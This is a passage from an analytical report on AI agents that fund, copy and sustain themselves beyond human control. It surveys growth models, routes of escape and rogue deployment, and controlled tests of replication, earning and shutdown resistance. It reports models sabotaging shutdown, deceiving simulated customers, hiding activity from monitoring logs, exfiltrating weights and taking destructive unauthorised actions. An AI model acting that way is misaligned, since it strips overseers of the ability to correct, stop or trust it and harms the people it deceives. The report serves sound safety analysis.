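The illustration assumes that a copy's chances don't depend on how many others there are. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, drop that assumption. They model agents that add to their numbers mainly by hacking, for instance by stealing access keys or taking over computers, so these agents need not earn anything. In each time interval, an attempt to add agents succeeds with probability p. Success adds an average of κ new agents for every existing one, and a fraction μ of the existing agents is lost. The expected change over the interval is:

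change in N = N × (κp − μ)

The population grows if p is greater than μ ÷ κ. When agents work alone, p depends on how capable each one is, and starting with more of them doesn't raise it. When they share discoveries and divide up the work, p rises with N. The population can then have a critical size, below which it shrinks and above which it grows. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect.

In one example, 16 agents working together succeed 10% of the time, but the population grows only if the success rate reaches 20%, which takes about 463 agents. A laboratory that tested only 16 agents would see the population shrink and might wrongly conclude that the model was safe to deploy in any number.

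The critical size of 463 depends heavily on how much agents gain from working together. Crawley and Tanaka assume that doubling the population cuts the remaining chance of failure by about 2.4%. The critical size would be about 13,400 if the parameter behind that gain were half as large, and about 86 if it were twice as large. Nobody has measured this parameter for this kind of task. According to Crawley and Tanaka, OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published results for teams of agents on cybersecurity-related tasks stop at 16. They call their model a toy theory and do not say that any existing population is near the threshold. The model also assumes that compute never becomes scarce and that defenders find the same fraction of agents however many there are, although a population of thousands would probably attract more attention than a small one.

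### Why agents cost more to run than ordinary malware

An AI agent's own program may be as small as a computer virus, but it does nothing useful without a language model, and a frontier model needs expensive processors for every step it takes. Keeping each copy of the agent running is therefore expensive, even though copying its files is cheap. A virus can run in the background of an old laptop using electricity that the victim pays for, so it can spread to a million machines at almost no cost to its author.

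An infected laptop is therefore of limited use to the agent. It could store the agent's program and memory, but the agent would still have to buy inference or find powerful hardware elsewhere. Such hardware is much scarcer than laptops, and its owners have more reason to monitor its use. An agent that uses a small model can run on more machines but will probably earn less.

Theft moves this cost to someone else. Crawley and Tanaka compare it to cryptojacking, in which hackers secretly use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. An agent with a stolen access key could buy inference on the victim's account, and it would hardly need to break even until the victim noticed the bill. Victims cancel stolen keys, so the agent would need a steady supply of new ones, which would make the race against takedowns harder.

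### Lawful work and crime

Lawful work may not stay profitable for long. If an agent can earn $200 a week from blogging, its developer has a reason to run ten, and so does everyone else. Ten agents would publish 20,000 posts a week for roughly the same readers. As more agents enter a market, the price of the work falls towards the running cost of the cheapest agent that can do it. The agents would also compete with ordinary companies, which can buy newer models as they come out and don't have to avoid identity checks. The average self-sovereign agent might then earn just enough to keep running, with nothing left to pay for copies of itself.

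Falling profit margins could keep such agents in check if they stay within the law, and a commenter on the forum post *The Agentic Clusterfuck* saw this as the main hope. But an agent that can barely pay for its compute has the most to gain from fraud. Qu and colleagues note that people already use language models for spam, phishing and other scams, and that an agent could refine these methods by watching which messages bring in money. It could also hire people online to do what it can't do itself. Agents may try something illicit even when they aren't short of money. A research team affiliated with Alibaba found an agent attempting unauthorised cryptocurrency mining during training, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026).

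Selection could make this worse. The essay *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?* argues that agents that earn more than they spend will survive, then replicate and evolve. If a few copies in a lineage turn to crime and earn more than the rest, they can pay for more copies, which inherit their methods. The lineage could become mostly criminal even if most of the original copies never changed their behaviour.

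However, victims of crime complain, which gives hosting companies a reason to delete the agent's copies. In the earlier example, suppose that fraud raised the copying rate from 0.5 to 0.7 but doubled the takedown rate to 0.8. The criminal copies would die out while the honest ones carried on. Returns from crime would also fall as agents competed for a limited number of victims and people became more careful. Crime therefore benefits an agent only where enforcement is slow. It is hard to say how common slow enforcement is, and it may vary greatly between countries.

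### Objections to the model

Qu and colleagues respond to several reasons for thinking that self-sovereign agents will not matter much.

Some people think such agents will never pay for themselves. Qu and colleagues accept that profitability is a real difficulty for now, but reply that an agent needs to be profitable only in a narrow line of work, or only some of the time, and that costs are falling. They are right about narrow work, since one good niche would be enough. Occasional profits would be enough if the agent has savings or can shut most of itself down between jobs. Falling costs help less than they seem to, because competitors' costs fall too, which pushes prices down.

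Qu and colleagues changed their minds about the evidence. Their March draft cited the Remote Labor Index, a test of agents on freelance projects, as part of the evidence that agents could cover their costs on a range of tasks. In April they cited the same test as evidence that agents struggle to produce economic value consistently, and added their reply to this objection. The reply shows that self-funding agents are possible, but it gives no good reason to expect them soon.

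Another objection is that developers have little reason to build something they can't control. Qu and colleagues answer that platforms can suspend an agent's accounts or change their rules at any time, so an agent that depends on no single platform is a safer source of income. That gives a developer a reason to want protection from platforms, but not to give up the keys. In *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), the person who deploys a money-making agent holds the owner keys and "harvests the surplus". A profit-seeking developer would most likely build an agent that only the developer can easily stop. Such an agent would be a serious problem for the police, but they could still arrest the developer.

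Qu and colleagues also answer, more convincingly, that some people will release ownerless agents as an experiment, out of ideology or to do harm. One such person is enough, and threats of legal liability may not deter someone who expects to stay anonymous. They compare this to the early days of Bitcoin, the World Wide Web and the GNU free software project. The comparison supports the idea that people release things without expecting a profit, but it doesn't show that an agent could survive alone, because thousands of volunteers and companies have kept those projects going.

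Finally, such agents might be too rare to matter. Qu and colleagues concede that control by cloud companies and governments would make them rarer, but argue that a few systems that fund themselves, copy themselves and resist shutdown could have a disproportionate effect, as early malware and botnets (networks of hijacked computers) did. This is true if the agents multiply quickly. At the rates in the birth–death example, ten copies would become about 10,000 in ten weeks. But malware spread so widely because each new copy cost almost nothing, whereas an agent that buys its own compute would have to pay for each copy's. A few agents living on translation fees might not grow in number for years. Rarity is much less reassuring if the agents can steal compute, or if a single copy is capable enough to do serious damage before anyone finds it.

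## How agents could leave human control

Agents could leave human control by at least six routes. In the best-known one, a model copies its own weights and escapes from its developer. Most of the others involve no theft, and in some the agent never disobeys anyone. Each route takes several steps, and blocking any one of them is enough to stop it. But the people who could block a step often have no reason to, or don't know that they should.

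### METR's work on rogue replication

METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, described an early version of the problem in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023). In METR's description, a system capable of "autonomous replication and adaptation" has four abilities: it can make money (for example through freelance work or cybercrime), use that money to get computing power, install its own weights and software on new machines, and recognise when a strategy has failed and try another. These abilities largely overlap with Qu and colleagues' three loops.

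METR did not require the system to be able to escape from its developer, because the system might already have access to the weights. METR worried that it would be hard to put an upper limit on the damage, since anyone assessing such a system would have to consider what thousands or millions of copies could do over years.

In 2024, METR followed this with an analysis of rogue replication. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey that draws on METR's analysis, treats replication as different in kind from other dangerous abilities because it would let AI systems operate beyond human oversight. The survey goes too far in concluding that shutting down servers no longer works once replication is reliable. Each shutdown still removes a copy, which offsets some of the new copying.

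The survey also considered how close AI systems were to being able to replicate. GPT-5 had a 50% success rate on software tasks that take a person about 2 hours and 17 minutes, while the estimated threshold for replication was tasks lasting weeks. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) cites a METR estimate that the length of task agents can complete doubles roughly every four months. If that pace held from GPT-5's release in August 2025, agents would reach tasks that take a person 40 hours, or a working week, around the end of 2026. Still, succeeding at half of a set of software tasks is very different from running a business while hosting companies keep deleting the agent.

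The rogue-replication variant of *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, described self-replicating AI systems spreading from mid-2026 and causing so many crises that the superpowers began to cooperate. As of late June 2026, Bollinger and colleagues knew of no confirmed loss of control. METR has turned to agents that stay inside AI companies, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is about such agents running without permission.

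### Escape from a developer

According to Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a model that survives outside its developer's computers has to obtain resources, copy out its weights, get the copy running on other compute, and stay there for a long time.

Bollinger and colleagues imagine an agent that does research inside a leading AI company. After a routine update to its training, it starts acting to preserve itself, and it works out that an upcoming evaluation could lead to its being modified or shut down. Over several weeks it makes legitimate-looking requests for extra compute and uses stolen credentials to copy its weights to an outside cloud service. By the time researchers notice the unusual use of resources and try to isolate the agent, several copies are running elsewhere. The copies pay for more compute with cryptocurrency, which they first earn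 as rewards for reporting software flaws.

The company's best chance to stop the agent came weeks before the theft, when a manager might have ended the plan by asking what the extra compute was for. Limits on outgoing data could also stop the copying, even if nobody suspected the agent, because a frontier model's weights are very large files and there are few legitimate reasons to move them off the company's network.

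Once a copy is outside, the company needs help from others. Firms that rent out powerful processors could refuse to serve the agent, but they would have to check every customer for these machines, nearly all of whom are human. At first, investigators could trace the copies back to the company that built them, but Bollinger and colleagues expect this to become harder as the agent acquires its own infrastructure.

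The scenario also requires a model that tries to escape. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* notes that agents have tried to escape in controlled tests, but usually in response to specific triggers.

Stealing weights may also become less important. Models increasingly get better results by doing more computation when used, and Bollinger and colleagues point out that an agent could buy this computation through accounts with several commercial sellers, which is currently possible under a pseudonym. That would be easier than theft, but the agent would still depend on its sellers.

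### A rogue deployment on the developer's computers

Agents could escape a company's control while still running on its machines. METR defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Such agents would have to get compute while appearing to do ordinary work, keep their activity out of the monitoring records, and then survive attempts to remove them. Staying out of the records matters most, because the company can switch off its machines. METR judged that agents inside the companies in early 2026 could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but not highly robust ones.

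A small deployment could have large effects if its agents help to build the next model. Apollo Research has mapped how this could lead to loss of control if an AI company uses a system for its own AI research and that system is highly capable, misaligned and inclined to scheme. If the system passes its misalignment on to its successors, it doesn't need to copy itself anywhere, because the company will release those successors to millions of customers.

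Checking each new model with tools that the old one did not help build could interrupt this, as could keeping enough people involved. The essay *Engineering a Safer World*, which applies Nancy Leveson's book of the same name to AI, warns that automating research leaves fewer people who could blow the whistle or question a bad decision. A company with an undiscovered rogue deployment has control without oversight, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face incident. Replication outside the company damages both, because the company's logs don't cover the new copies and it can't shut them down.

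### A customer's agent that gets its own money and hosting

Suppose a small firm asks an agent to keep its online shop running, and lets it take payments and rent servers. The agent opens a cryptocurrency wallet because some customers want to pay that way. It rents a backup server from a second company in case the first one fails, and pays for it from the wallet. A year later the firm closes the shop and cancels the accounts it knows about, but the backup server keeps taking orders.

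The agent in this example may not be misaligned, since it is following its instructions and every step looked sensible at the time. It could run on an open-weight model or buy a closed model's outputs, without anyone stealing weights.

The chain is easiest to interrupt before the agent has funds that the firm can't reach. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, recommend hard limits on how fast an agent can act and how much it can use in total. They compare these limits to the circuit breakers that halt trading on financial markets, and admit that the right limits are hard to choose. Limits on the firm's accounts would not restrain the backup, because it has a separate wallet and host.

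The firm may not be paying much attention by then. Experts told Bollinger and colleagues that as agents prove useful, people review the agents' work less carefully, lose track of what the agents have done and hand over decisions they never meant to delegate. The paper treats an authorised agent that drifts beyond its limits as a more urgent problem than an escaped one, because drifting requires only abilities that agents already have.

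Someone else might notice the backup. Most frontier models run on a few cloud services, and Bollinger and colleagues consider traffic to those services the most reliable place to look. But an agent running an open-weight model on its own rented hardware sends them no traffic, and a shop that takes orders at all hours would not look unusual to the company hosting it.

### Deliberate release

A person can release an ownerless agent by downloading an open-weight model, choosing its goal, giving it some starting money and destroying the keys. This avoids the hardest parts of an escape, because the agent needs no hidden motive and doesn't have to get past anyone's security. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* distinguishes agents that people deploy to self-replicate from agents that do so on their own initiative, and finds that the second kind face additional barriers.

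Developers who want a profit will probably keep the keys, but someone acting from ideology or curiosity may destroy them so that no one can use them to stop the agent.

Before an agent is released, the law can work only by deterring the person who would release it. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, accepts that liability suits cases where a company is behind the agents, but says it does not cover agents with no owner. Once the agent is running, the law can act only on the hosts and the sellers of model outputs. If the person got the agent's starting money from an exchange that checks identities, investigators may be able to identify them, but that would not stop the agent.

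### Abandonment

An owner can also lose control of an agent without meaning to. Most abandoned agents will stop when a payment card expires, but Qu and colleagues note that an agent able to acquire its own resources could keep running after its operator loses interest or disappears. They compare one risk of self-sovereign agents to the novel *Daemon*, in which a program outlives its creator and recruits people to commit murder.

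Why an agent was abandoned affects what anyone can do about it. An owner who has lost interest still has the key and could stop the agent within minutes if asked. An owner who has lost the key can answer for the agent in court but may be unable to command it. If the owner dies without passing on the key, the heirs may not even know the agent exists.

Owners can prevent all three cases when they set the agent up. They could give a second person a key, or design the agent to stop unless someone renews its permission every month. The renewal requirement might stop a useful agent because its owner was on holiday, so people who sell agents as reliable have a reason to leave it out.

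An abandoned agent could also become more dangerous over time. Reid and colleagues warn that long-lived agents can accumulate resources and information. An agent without an owner may go years without security updates, and a thief who took it over would get its savings and customer records.

### Many agents that nobody planned as a group

In the last route, every agent has an owner and an off switch, but nobody controls what the agents do together. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin, Leibo and colleagues (2025) expect a vast economy of AI agents to emerge spontaneously, closely connected to the human one and too fast for people to oversee directly.

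The process would be gradual. Companies would connect their agents to shared marketplaces, and the agents would begin to rely on tools and ratings that other agents produce. Common habits would form and become hard to change, and other businesses would eventually depend on the results. Some of this has started. Reid and colleagues cite work by the UK AI Security Institute on tools that agents use through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. The share of these tools with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. But Reid and colleagues also say that nobody has yet seen agents capture or write their own infrastructure on a large scale.

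Interrupting this is mainly a coordination problem. Reid and colleagues observe that no central party on the open internet has the authority to shut down everyone's agents. Any company can switch off its own agents, but it would lose business to competitors that left theirs running. Marketplace operators are better placed to act because they can suspend trading for everyone at once.

Agents could also cooperate against their owners. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, a population can grow by recruiting agents that are already running as well as by starting new ones. A recruited agent's owner could still stop it, but might not know there was a reason to. Crawley and Tanaka recommend "population pacing", which means putting gradually larger groups of agents into controlled environments and measuring how their hacking ability increases with group size. A developer could then stop adding agents before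 the group became large enough to sustain its own growth.

### The routes compared

| Route | Who starts it | Is misalignment needed? | Must anyone steal weights? | Who could notice first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escape from a developer | The model | Usually | Yes, unless it buys a model's outputs | The developer's security staff |
| Rogue deployment | Agents inside the company | Usually | No | The developer's staff or monitoring systems |
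| Customer's agent | The customer, without intending it | No | No | The customer, from bills and records, or a host |
| Deliberate release | A person | No | No, with an open-weight model | Hosts, model sellers or victims |
| Abandonment | The owner, often by accident | No | No | A host, or an heir who knows about the agent |
| Many agents | Nobody in particular | No | No | Whoever runs the marketplaces they use |

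Training models to act as their developers intend would therefore help most with the first two routes. It could make the other routes less harmful, but even a well-behaved agent can keep running after its owner dies.

### When a malfunction is enough

Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has, or could get for itself, enough resources, access and ability to cause loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. The trigger could be misalignment or a "pure malfunction", a fault unrelated to the system's goals.

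Their example of a pure malfunction comes from GPT-2 and GPT-3. When users asked some of these models about a particular rare string of letters, the models explained the word "distribute" instead. This was harmless in a chatbot, but the danger from a similar fault in an agent would depend on what the agent could reach and what it was allowed to do there, which Stix and colleagues call affordances and permissions. An agent that can open a social media site has an affordance, but it also needs permission to post. An agent that can create cloud accounts and manage credentials can allocate resources to itself or widen its own access.

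According to Bollinger and colleagues, an Amazon Web Services coding agent assigned to fix a routine bug in December 2025 decided to delete and rebuild the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. The agent had far more access than the job required, but no hostile goal. If it had also been able to change the engineers' credentials and start servers with another company, the same mistake could have been much harder to reverse.

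According to Stix and colleagues, society could enter the state of vulnerability because people give AI systems wider access, either for profit or because their competitors do. An AI system could also get around its limits and take that access itself. They recommend giving each system only the permissions its task requires, but expect commercial pressure to erode this practice over time. Once society is in a state of vulnerability, they argue, most paths eventually lead to loss of control, because nobody can prove in advance that a system will never malfunction.

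The argument shows that nobody can guarantee safety, but its last step doesn't follow, because the likelihood of disaster depends on how quickly safeguards improve. If the chance of disaster stayed at 1% a year, it would add up to about 63% over a century, but if it started at 1% and halved every year, the total would never exceed 2%.

A malfunction is also unlikely to produce a self-sovereign agent, because a broken agent would probably be bad at finding customers and paying rent. The exception is a narrow fault, such as one that makes an agent ignore the command to stop but leaves its other abilities intact. In a power grid or a weapons system, a malfunction can do enormous damage even if it also impairs the agent's other abilities.

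### Are self-sovereign agents inevitable?

Dean Ball, writing in Hyperdimensional in 2026, calls self-sovereign agents inevitable. Some of the abilities they need also make agents useful to businesses, and Ball expects others to emerge as agents become more intelligent and take on longer tasks. Any capable agent with a long-term objective may also find it rational to protect its money, compute and copies, since losing them would hinder that objective. Even if one company learned to prevent this, nobody could make every other AI company in the world use its methods.

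Ball also reports meeting people, some of them wealthy, who say they intend to release swarms of self-sovereign agents. Some see this as performance art, and others are convinced computation can never be unsafe. Ball does not name them, and carrying out such a plan is much harder than announcing it. But a rich sponsor could pay to keep agents running for years before the agents could support themselves.

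Others make a more limited claim. Hermes (2026), in *Guilty On Two Counts*, quotes a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank: "If sovereign agents are not already possible, they will be soon." Sovereign agents could be possible for a long time without anyone creating one, especially if the companies that would have to supply them refuse.

One reader of Ball's essay was outraged that people who build uncontrollable systems call the outcome inevitable and wait for someone else to stop them. Stix and colleagues do consider it implausible that society will avoid a state of vulnerability, given the economic pressures, but they say the outcome is not fixed and developers can still decide where to deploy their systems. Tomašev and colleagues likewise believe that design choices could steer the agent economy even if it emerges without a plan.

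Much of the disagreement comes from treating the first such agent and a lasting population as the same event. Ball is probably right about the first, because somebody will release an agent if enough people can do so cheaply. But whether it survives depends on how fast it copies itself compared with how fast copies are taken down, and hosts and model sellers can affect both. At the rates in the earlier example, where copying was faster, a single release died out 80% of the time. With twenty independent releases, all would die out only about 1% of the time. If hosts and model sellers made takedowns faster than copying, all twenty would eventually die out.

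Faster takedowns might still not clear the internet of such agents. *Evolutionary AI Control* (2026) points out that new escapes can sustain an unauthorised population even while every existing lineage declines. Suppose each copy makes 0.4 new ones a day, people remove copies at a rate of 0.5 per copy per day, and someone releases one more agent every day. The population would average about ten copies for as long as the releases continued. People could contain a nuisance of that size, and it would be much better than unlimited growth.

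Providers can later change which of these outcomes they allow. A hosting company, for example, can tighten its rules if the first agents cause trouble. But a developer that publishes a model's weights can't undo the release, because it can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

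## What controlled tests show about copying, earning and resisting shutdown

Most of the ways humans could lose control of an agent depend on its ability to copy itself, pay its bills or keep running when somebody wants it off. Researchers have tested these abilities in controlled settings, usually one at a time. They have tested copying most thoroughly, and agents got much better at it during 2026. The tests of earning and shutdown resistance are harder to interpret.

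### Copying one step at a time

Copying first drew wide attention in December 2024, when Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai published a test of two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba. They gave each model the tools to run commands on a computer and told it to start a separate copy of itself. Alibaba's model succeeded in 90% of trials and Meta's in 50%. Critics objected that the set-up made copying easy. The model's files were already on the machine, so it didn't have to steal, buy or break into anything. It only had to copy a folder and start a program, which is routine for anyone who can use a command line.

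RepliBench, a benchmark that the UK AI Security Institute released in 2025, covers the steps that the Fudan study left out. Its 20 evaluations test four skills: obtaining compute, obtaining weights, installing a copy on new compute, and persisting there. In some tasks, an agent must pass a financial service's identity check or buy a server from a cloud provider. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) gives results over time for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two closed models from the summer of 2025 succeeded more than 60% of the time.

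The institute also compared five unnamed leading models in the third quarter of 2025. The best scores were 84% for obtaining compute, 80% for obtaining weights, 70% for persisting and 46% for installing a copy. The lowest of these was for installing a copy, the step that the Fudan team had made easy.

These tasks are simplified versions of real ones. The institute thought the models of 2025 were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. Because the scores are averages, a model could score 70% for persistence and still fail every time at a task it couldn't avoid in practice. The institute had also told the models what to do, and it had no evidence of a model trying to copy itself spontaneously. Another benchmark, *SOCK* (2025), found significant obstacles to persistent replication, including models' difficulty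 in retaining information over a long task.

### Copying from start to finish

In May 2026, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, tested the steps as one sequence in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. The nonprofit told agents to break into deliberately vulnerable servers, install a model there and start a working copy. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model that runs on a single data-centre processor, succeeded in 33% of attempts. The larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 6% to 19%. Successful copies could repeat the process on a new target.

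Claude Opus 4.6 scored 81% and GPT-5.4 scored 33%, but for installing another model's weights rather than their own. Closed models cannot access their own weights, so Palisade had them install Qwen's, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. Opus showed that it could install a model weaker than itself on a hacked machine.

Wizwand's *Autonomous replication on target-1 (citrusdrop) API model runs*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, has what appear to be Palisade's figures for one of the servers:

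| Model | Released | Runs | Refusals | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 | 0 | 6% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 50 | 3 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 43 | 6 | 16% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 127 | 42 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 40 | 4 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 82 | 46 | 33% |

GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, and its success rate drops to about 15% if refusals count as failures. Refusals offer less protection with open-weight models, as the AI Security Institute found their safeguards much harder to defend. The rise from 6% to 81% in nine months is more striking than any single score, although it is based on one server and fewer than 40 completed attempts per model.

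Palisade chose servers with known weaknesses, and a real network might have none that an agent could use. Someone might also notice the agent copying model weights across the network. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals automating familiar hacking techniques than about models getting out of control.

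A month later, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), working in Canada and the UK, published a longer test in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. They built a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from one computer to another, around an open-weight model that fits on one graphics processor. They released it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines seeded with common security flaws. Each run lasted seven days without human help. On average, the worm took control of 23.1 machines and installed itself on 20.4 of them, or 61.8% of the network. The longest line of copies reached seven generations.

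These results weaken the argument that agents are too expensive to spread like ordinary malware. The worm ran its model on hijacked machines with graphics processors, and weaker machines sent queries to those. It therefore needed no income and no account with a model provider. An infected laptop that can't run the model can still be useful to an agent if the agent also controls a powerful machine that the laptop can reach.

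However, the model had a lot of help from software that Guan and colleagues wrote, which divided the work into stages, stored what the worm had discovered and supplied technical guidance when the model needed it. They credit this software with making up for much of what a small model doesn't know. Their result is therefore better evidence about what a person could release on purpose than about what a model could do after escaping alone. The 61.8% also depends on the flaws they planted. They deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding, so the test shows little about how long its copies would survive on a network whose owners were looking for them.

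In October, Anthropic researchers looked at whether copying requires powerful hardware. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes two main experiments. In one, the researchers split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. The model ran at 0.39 tokens a second (Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*), so it would take between five and six minutes to write a hundred words.

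In the other experiment, they planted a worm on one of eight simulated Android devices and told it to set up a working model on each of the others. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. The worm that spread therefore used a different model from the one that ran on the cheap boxes. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Even then, they think such a worm might take days to double in number.

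Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, called the experiment "engineered to succeed". He pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the researchers had told them to spread, and that the target machines required no login. The lack of a login is his strongest objection, since getting in is often the hardest part. Zhou and Freeman concede this and call their results an upper bound. Saxton quotes their admission that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Telling the agents to spread is less of a flaw, because someone who released a worm on purpose would do the same.

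The agents in these tests copied files, so each copy started out much like the last. A model could also reproduce by training a new model, or by changing its own weights as it copies them. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, found that small language models can replicate and evolve in these ways, but that teaching offspring is still technically and economically infeasible for a large model. Selection also lowered the models' mutation rates. A language model can cut its own rate to zero, which may limit how far it evolves. If criminal methods spread through a lineage of large agents by selection, the variation would probably have to come from changes to their code, tools or notes rather than to the model.

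### Earning

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues released in October 2025, tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development and 3D animation. In the best reported result, cited by Qu and colleagues, an agent called Manus completed 2.5% of the projects to a professional standard. If each attempt cost $2 in compute, the agent would spend $80 per completed project. Reputation would probably be a bigger problem, since a freelancer who disappointed 39 out of 40 clients would soon have trouble finding more.

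Agents have become far better at long tasks since then, so the 2.5% baseline from 2025 is a poor guide to what they could complete in late 2026. The test was also easier than real paid work in one way, because the agents didn't have to find clients, agree a price or collect the money.

Vending-Bench tests whether an agent can manage a business over time. Andon Labs, a company that studies agents running businesses, published it in early 2025. The agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200 in cash and stock, against $844 for the one person who took the same test. But every model failed in some runs. In one, the agent decided its business had closed and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

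Andon Labs later made the simulation harder and extended it to a full year. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 on average. It sometimes did this dishonestly, for instance by promising a customer a refund and then deciding not to pay it. Andon Labs had told the agent to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, which put it in roughly the position of an agent that must earn to survive. The result partly supports Qu and colleagues' worry that such an agent could drift into fraud, though the customers were simulated and the agent may have realised they were.

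Real customers were harder to manage. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. The agent sold metal cubes at a loss and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. Anthropic tried again with newer models and better tools for tracking costs. It reported in December 2025 that loss-making weeks had mostly ended, but staff could still talk the agent into bad deals.

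In both phases, people stocked the shelves, the customers were mostly Anthropic employees, and Anthropic supplied the model. A self-sovereign agent would have to pay for its own model. A profit of $50 a week from the shop would not cover even the $168 it costs to run MiniMax's M2.5 for a week at the advertised rate. Qu and colleagues note a lack of comprehensive benchmarks that measure revenue and running costs together, so good results in a simulated shop don't show whether an agent would break even. They also warn that small mistakes can grow over a long run because agents build on their own earlier outputs, and a test that lasts a few hours would miss most of that growth.

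### Resisting shutdown

Palisade Research ran the best-known experiments on shutdown in 2025. It gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Some models interfered with the shutdown to keep working. OpenAI's o3 did so in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 with one. A larger study that September included Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that models interfered in up to 97% of runs in some set-ups, even when told not to.

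Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind offered a less alarming explanation. The models had been told to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not which mattered more. When the researchers rewrote the instructions to give the shutdown priority even if problems remained, Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped resisting.

When Palisade then ran its own tests with clearer instructions, resistance generally fell, but Grok 4 and o3 still interfered with shutdown in some runs. Models also resisted more when Palisade told them they would never run again after the shutdown. That looks more like self-preservation than confusion, although a model trained on human writing might just be continuing a familiar story. Neither explanation fits well with the finding that models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it appeared in the system prompt, where developers put their standing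 instructions.

Confusion therefore probably accounts for much of the resistance, but not all of it. An agent that resists shutdown because it is strongly driven to finish its task is still a problem for its operator, though clear instructions are an easy partial remedy. The experiments show less about whether people could stop such an agent, since the researchers could have cut the machine's power in each case without the model's cooperation.

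Agents can also attack each other without any threat of shutdown. According to SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*, Anthropic had three copies of one Claude model rewrite a shared program in another programming language and gave them conflicting goals. The agents attacked one another with self-replicating malware. That complicates the AI Security Institute's 2025 finding that models had not tried to replicate spontaneously. But such malware is much simpler than a model copying its own weights, and the agents used it as a weapon and showed no sign of trying to escape.

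Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, which makes experiments on their inclinations less reliable. The AI Security Institute used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 records of its past tests for signs that models were underperforming on purpose. The institute found no model reasoning openly about doing so, but in a few cases models noticed they were being tested and acted differently.

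### Why separate successes don't add up to a working agent

An agent that passes a separate test of each step may still fail at the whole process. Suppose the process has five steps and the agent succeeds at each one 80% of the time, independently of the others. It completes all five with probability:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

Multiplying RepliBench's best scores (84%, 80%, 46% and 70%) gives an even lower figure, about 22%. This assumes that a single model achieved all four scores, and it doesn't include earning any money.

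The steps are not independent, so multiplying their separate scores can give the wrong figure for the whole process. A careless early choice can ruin everything that follows, which would make the true figure lower, but one badly protected server might make several steps easy at once. Palisade's test of the whole copying process is therefore better evidence. Combining steps is also difficult in itself, as Anthropic's test showed with small models that could do many of the steps individually.

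The 33% chance of completing all five steps assumes that the agent gets only one attempt. If failure has no consequences and the agent can try each step up to three times, it gets past any one step 99.2% of the time and completes all five about 96% of the time. Similarly, if ten copies each try the whole process once and their results are independent, there is a 98% chance that at least one succeeds.

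Failure often has consequences, though. Suppose half of all failures get the agent caught and removed, while the other half are harmless and let it try again. It then gets past each step with probability 0.8 ÷ 0.9, or about 89%, and completes all five about 55% of the time. Copies of the same model also tend to fail for the same reasons, so if the model can never pass a certain identity check, running a thousand copies won't help.

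Copies can also learn from each other's failures. In Anthropic's tests, small models left notes for later copies of themselves. Nolan reports that success at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. A developer who tested only the first generation would have underestimated later generations' abilities.

Palisade built a public simulator of repeated copying, using the success rates and copying times from its tests. In one scenario, Opus produced 13,000 copies within twelve hours, according to The Decoder. That is a doubling about every 53 minutes, whereas Zhou and Freeman expect a worm on household devices to take days. The simulator sets no limit on the number of targets, though each would have to be vulnerable and powerful enough to run a language model. It also appears to give every copy Opus's hacking ability, although Opus installed Qwen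 in the test.

### What nobody has measured

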